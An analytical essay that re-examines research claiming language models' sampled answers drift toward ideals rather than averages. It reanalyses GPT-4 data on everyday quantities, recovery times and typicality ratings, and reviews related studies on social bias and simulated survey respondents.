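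The television example that opened the first version of the work also has a problem. The text gives GPT-4's sample at temperature zero as 2.5 hours, but the results table gives 3.5, the same as the reported average, which would mean no drift toward the ideal. At the usual temperature of 0.8, the sample was 3.25 hours, only 7% of the way from the average of 3.36 to the ideal of 1.85.

The near-zero correlation with people is therefore hard to interpret. If GPT-4's samples barely depend on the question, their drift can't match anybody's. Normalised drift is also enormous for car washes, where the average and the ideal nearly coincide:

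$$\hat\alpha = \frac{12.02 - 3.34}{12.02 - 12.00} = 434$$

If this value is included in the correlation, it accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the GPT-4 data, so the result depends mainly on how people answered one question about washing cars.

Even with good data, normalised drift would be the wrong measure of whether two value systems agree. Two people could share every ideal and still differ in how strongly those ideals affect the first number they think of.

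GPT-4's ideal and the human ideal, however, lie on the same side of their respective averages for 31 of the 36 quantities. (This count includes smoking, for which only the 2024 version gives the human figures.) Two of the five exceptions are car washes and miles walked, where GPT-4's ideal was almost equal to its average. A third is servings of carbohydrates, for which GPT-4 gave an average of 4.57 and an ideal of 139.5, which looks like a number of grams. For the other two, coffee and laundry, GPT-4's ideal was above its average, while the human ideal was below the human average.

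These tables don't support a main finding of *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, that the direction of the model's ideal often clashes with human judgement. They do show a difference in how strict the ideals are. GPT-4 put the ideal at exactly zero for 19 quantities, and people did so for only one, cheating on a partner. For underage drinking among high-school students, people's mean ideal was 13.71% and GPT-4's was 0%. People may have given a figure they thought realistic, while GPT-4 may have taken "ideal" literally.

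The 500-concept test used a different sampling question, so it may not share the fault in the 36-quantity table. GPT-4's shares in the two tests are almost the same (68% and 67%), but this proves little, because giving the same answer every time can also produce such a share. Checking the individual samples from the larger test would show whether they vary sensibly with the question.

### A small rerun

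The exploratory project *Prescriptive Bias in LLM Sampling* repeated the test in May 2026 with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. It asked about 25 everyday quantities, ten times each, with neutral wording such as "What is the number of hours a person sleeps in a night?" Drift was positive for 11 of the 25. For several others it was zero, because the model gave the same number for the average, the ideal and the sample.

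At GPT-4's rate, about 17 of the 25 would have been positive. The largest pull toward the ideal was for sleep (α̂ = 1.17), and the largest pull away from it was for sugary drinks (−1.09). Across 15 of the quantities, mean normalised drift stayed between −0.07 and 0 at every temperature from 0 to 1.2. These results come from one person's project with one small model, so they deserve little weight against a test of 444 concepts, but nobody seems to have published a larger replication.

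The original measure calculates drift from the average that the model reports. That average may be wrong, so a sample can move away from it and still get closer to the truth. The project also checked for this, using 24 quantities with published real-world figures. GPT-4o mini's sample was closer to the real figure than its reported average was in ten cases, further away in eight and equally close in six.

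## Recovery times, typical examples and simulated people

The same kind of error could do more harm in a medical estimate than in an estimate of how much television people watch. In a case study in *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad and colleagues asked GPT-4 to act as a doctor and give a patient's recovery time in weeks from a list of four symptoms. They then asked it for the average and ideal recovery times. For 26 of 35 lists, GPT-4's first answer, the sample, fell on the ideal side of the average it reported (p = 0.003). The ideal was nearly always shorter than the average, so these samples were usually shorter than the average too.

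The published table has 34 lists. The sample is on the ideal side in 25 of them, equals the average in six and is on the other side in three. These are five of the lists, with times in weeks:

| Symptoms | Average | Ideal | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful urination, abnormal discharge, testicular pain, pelvic pain | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fever, chills, shortness of breath, skin sores | 4.1 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
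| Chest pain, shortness of breath, heart attack, fatigue | 12.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Mild fever, headache, runny nose, rash | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Increased thirst, frequent urination, fatigue, blurred vision | 9.5 | 4.0 | 12.0 |

Across the table, the sampled recovery times are a mean of 0.28 weeks, or about two days, shorter than the reported averages. The reported averages have a mean of 5.9 weeks, so the difference is about 5%. The list about painful urination, which has the largest difference, appears twice with identical figures. Counting it once lowers the mean difference to 0.23 weeks.

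Rounding down explains only part of the result. In seven rows, the sample is the reported average minus half a week, as when 12.5 becomes 12. Of the 34 averages, 27 end in half a week, perhaps because GPT-4 was giving the middle of a range such as "six to seven weeks". If we treat those seven rows as ties, 18 samples are still on the ideal side and only three are on the other.

The sample rose in all four lists where the ideal is longer than the average. A habit of giving short recovery times would not produce that. But four lists are very few, and in two of them the sample rose to a whole number.

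None of this shows that GPT-4's samples would endanger patients. The study has no real recovery data, so the shorter times may be more accurate than the averages. Some lists don't have a sensible answer. One (thirst, frequent urination and blurred vision) suggests diabetes and another (tremors, stiffness, slowed movement and balance problems) suggests Parkinson's disease, and people don't recover from either in 12 weeks. The project page, *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, calls the faster discharges "an obvious patient-safety concern", which would be fair if a hospital acted on such numbers and they were too short. A proper test would give models the records of patients whose recovery times are known and check whether the models' estimates are too short or too long.

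### Typical examples

Sivaprasad and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's judgements of what is typical reflect ideals, using descriptions that Bear and Knobe had written for their human study. The descriptions covered eight categories (high-school teachers, dogs, salads, grandmothers, hospitals, stereo speakers, vacations and cars), with six descriptions for each. GPT-4 rated from 0 to 7 how average and how ideal each description was. It also rated each as a "good example", a "paradigmatic example" and a "prototypical example" of its category, and the researchers averaged these three ratings into one score.

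In two cases the average and ideal ratings were equal. In 39 of the other 46, the combined score was on the ideal side of the average rating (p < 0.001).

A model could easily take "good example" as a question about quality. Using only the "prototypical" rating avoids this problem. That rating was on the ideal side of the average rating in 31 cases, equal to it in 13 and on the other side in two. The word "good" therefore inflates the result, but the result also appears without it.

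The remaining effect is uneven. The "prototypical" rating was above the average rating for 23 of the 24 descriptions that were more ideal than average, but below it for only eight of the 22 that were less ideal. GPT-4 may have given higher ratings when asked about examples than when asked about averages. In six of the eight categories, the mean combined score was higher than even the mean ideal rating. But a general tendency to rate examples higher can't explain why, among the less ideal descriptions, eight ratings were lower and only two were higher.

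The vacation ratings show how strong the effect can be. GPT-4 scored a two-month luxury tour of Europe 0 for average, 7 for ideal and 5.5 for prototypical. Scoring well as an ideal did not always make an example prototypical. A toy-sized purple dog with gigantic ears scored 0 for average and 4.5 for ideal, but only 1 for prototypical.

Five other models gave significant or borderline results. But the paper prints the same five p-values for its test of everyday quantities, so one of the two lists is probably a copying error.

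### Grandmothers and job applicants

Two of the grandmothers illustrate the theory. One enjoys baking and reading but is occasionally grumpy, and GPT-4 rated her 6.5 for average and 5.5 for ideal. Another bakes delicious cookies, knits beautiful sweaters and gives wonderful advice. GPT-4 rated her less average (5.5) but more ideal (7), and gave her a higher score as an example of a grandmother (7, compared with 6.5 for the first).

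Sivaprasad and colleagues draw a more worrying lesson from a third grandmother, aged 55, who likes casinos and rock concerts. Her combined score was only 4.5, and they take this as a sign that GPT-4 gives untraditional examples lower scores for being less ideal. But her ideal rating was 5.5, the same as that of the grandmother who bakes and reads, so the ideal can't explain the gap between their combined scores. The two differ in how average they were rated (2.5 against 6.5). If anything, the ideal rating raised her combined score, which was two points above her rating for being average.

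The researchers suggest that the same bias could affect models that choose job applicants or students, but they did not test this. An unusual applicant might well do badly because of the descriptive component, but the grandmother ratings give little reason to blame ideals. The researchers also hypothesise that the pull toward ideals underlies other known biases of language models, such as gender bias.

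Later evidence doesn't fit that hypothesis well. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave eleven models and roughly 500 people per survey the same short descriptions of people, which systematically varied details such as gender, race and education. In a survey about hiring, gender and race had no significant effect on the human ratings. The models were less willing to hire men than women, and the Llama and Mistral models preferred African American applicants to white ones. In a survey about renting out a home, people were less willing to invite transgender applicants to a viewing, but most instruction-tuned models were not.

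The same models still showed stereotypes in other tests. When a question could not be answered from the text, they tended to guess the stereotypical answer, and they wrote more toxic continuations of texts about African Americans than about European Americans. Weeber and colleagues think that naming a marginalised group triggers the approving answers that models learned in later training, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, the pull toward an ideal hides or even reverses some social biases, so it is unlikely to be a common cause of them.

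### Forecasts and advice

A pull toward the ideal is an error in a forecast, but it may be what someone wants from advice. A health department needs the real number when it asks a model how many sugary drinks people have, while someone who asks for a week's meal plan probably doesn't want one based on the average national diet.

The harm also depends on whose ideal the estimate reflects and whether the user knows that it reflects an ideal. A patient may welcome an optimistic target for returning to work. An employer who takes the same number for a forecast will plan for the patient to return too early, and a hospital that wants to free beds would also like a short estimate. Users who know that an estimate is optimistic can allow for it.

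Value alignment tries to make AI systems act on the right values, but better ideals would not fix the forecasts. A model that shared all of its user's values would still underestimate recovery times if its answers leaned toward what the user hoped for. Removing the pull toward the ideal from every answer would cause the opposite problem, since the model would then recommend whatever most people do. It would be better for a model to separate the question of what is typical from the question of what is ideal. GPT-4 can already partly do this, because its reported averages stayed accurate in the hobby experiments while its samples drifted. The simplest precaution is therefore to ask for an average when one needs an average.

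On their project page, Sivaprasad and colleagues advise developers to treat raw samples as "opinions with a moral tilt" and to correct or re-weight them wherever a system assumes that they reflect real statistics. They also want alignment researchers to check for the bias before relying on a model's reasoning or plans. Telling GPT-4 to avoid the drift didn't work in the hobby experiments, so re-weighting looks more promising. If samples follow the formula from the human experiments, P(x) ∝ f(x)e^{v(x)}, we can recover the frequencies by dividing out the value:

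$$f(x) \propto P(x)\,e^{-v(x)}$$

In the earlier example, 30, 45 and 60 minutes had values of −1, 0 and 1 and sampling probabilities of 0.072, 0.393 and 0.534. Multiplying the probabilities by 2.72, 1 and 0.37 gives roughly 0.196, 0.393 and 0.196. Rescaling these to add up to 1 recovers the original frequencies of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

The difficult part is estimating v(x). Asking the model for its ideal reveals the ideal, but not how strongly it influences the model's answers. One could estimate that influence by comparing samples with real frequencies, but anyone who has the real frequencies doesn't need the samples. The method would be useful only if a correction learned from well-measured quantities also worked for other quantities. It also can't restore answers that the model never gives, which is a serious limitation for models that give nearly the same number every time.

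### Simulated survey respondents

Some researchers now use language models in place of survey respondents. They describe a person in the prompt and ask the model to answer as that person would. These simulations are a good way to test whether models idealise people more generally, because the model's answers can be compared with real people's.

Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, simulated 5,441 respondents to a 2020 American election survey. Each prompt gave eight characteristics, such as age, race and party. For nine questions, the researchers decided in advance which answer was the socially desirable one, for example more spending on health insurance for people who can't afford it. They then measured how far the simulated answers leaned that way:

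$$D = \frac{S_{\text{model}} - S_{\text{human}}}{Z}$$

For questions with ordered answers, S is the mean answer and Z is the length of the scale. For other questions, S is the share choosing the desirable answer and Z is 1. A positive D means the model gave more desirable answers than people did, and the maximum D is 1. The mean D was 0.224 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.117 for Llama-3.1-70B and 0.187 for GPT-4.1-mini.

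All three models therefore leaned toward the desirable answers on average, though not on every question. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured gay marriage less often than the real respondents did. It also had a smaller mean gap than the 8B model, so the lean did not grow with model size here, though Sivaprasad and colleagues say it does in their own test.

Repeating the most common answer can produce a positive gap here too. If 70% of people choose the desirable answer and a model always gives it, D is 0.3. But on the question about gender roles, most people chose the neutral answer, that it "makes no difference" if the man works and the woman looks after the home, so repeating the common answer can't explain a positive gap. Llama-3.1-8B still leaned toward the desirable answer (D = 0.24), Llama-3.1-70B barely did (0.05), and GPT-4.1-mini leaned away from it.

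Politics is another confounder, because the desirable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions. A model with left-leaning views would get a positive score even if it had no tendency to please. The gender question divides left and right only weakly, so the mixed results there are a reason to be cautious about the averages.

The gap also depended on the wording. Asking what "this respondent" would think, in more neutral language, narrowed the gap for two of the models but widened it for Llama-3.1-70B. Telling the models that there were no desirable answers and asking them to be sincere widened GPT-4.1-mini's gap.

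*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) examines how models judge motives. In the story it uses, a doctor whose colleague bills an insurer for treatments that never took place either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or a newspaper. Simulated respondents rated the doctor's motives on a six-point scale, and the researchers compared the ratings with those of 867 people.

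When the doctor reported the fraud, Google's Gemma 4 12B rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did, and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. Four Claude models, including the recent Fable 5.1, also rated his concern for others higher than people did, and his self-interest and malice lower. Gemma rated the doctor who kept quiet lower than people did on every motive, including the good ones, so it was not generous to everyone. Its ratings seem to present the person who did the right thing as more purely good than people thought he was.

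Wu and Shi also tested Gemma with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect something in a network's internal activity. They put the probe's reading and the model's rating on the same scale, where 1 matches texts that state a motive outright and 0 matches texts that state its opposite. When the doctor reported the fraud within the clinic, the probe's reading for concern for others was only 0.05, but the model's rating was 0.79. For intent to harm, the reading was 0.10 and the rating was close to it, at −0.02. It therefore seems that the extra concern for others enters when the model gives its answer, while the intent to harm is already missing from what the probe can detect.

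Sivaprasad and colleagues left this kind of internal evidence to later work, but it comes from one fairly small model and one story. It also doesn't settle whether tuning is responsible, because the base model's ratings varied too little for a useful comparison.

Models can also idealise people by expecting them to be too rational. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, asked models to predict human choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles. The rational rule was to take the gamble with the higher expected value (the sum of each payoff times its probability). People's choices correlated with this rule at 0.48, while GPT-4o's predictions correlated with it at 0.94 when the model reasoned step by step. Its predictions for monkeys were closer to what people actually chose than its predictions for people were.

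Without step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's correlation with the rational rule was only 0.28. So the error supports the broad claim that models idealise people, but not the theory of response sampling, which is about answers given without such reasoning. Liu and colleagues note that people make the same mistake about one another, so a model could have learned it from human writing.

Many errors of simulated respondents are unrelated to ideals. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built models of individual people from their answers to more than 500 questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. Some errors were in the direction of an ideal. Compared with the real people, the simulated people were more trusting, more willing to pay taxes for other people's healthcare and better at quantitative reasoning. They also reported using Netflix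 and TikTok less, which resembles the drift in the television example.

The most common error was that the simulated answers varied less than the human ones, which happened in 154 of 164 outcomes. The models also relied heavily on demographic stereotypes and were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A pull toward the ideal would shift the average answer, but it would not by itself produce these errors.

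Other studies show that models' answers agree poorly with people's, but not in which direction they differ. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* that models and people diverge when a small change of wording greatly changes what a question means. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) summarises a survey about meat alternatives in which the best simulated samples reproduced their own results about as reliably as human samples did (0.86 against 0.87), but their average agreement with the human answers was below 0.50 in nearly every condition. This low agreement is evidence against using simulated respondents, but it doesn't show whether their answers were pulled toward the ideal.
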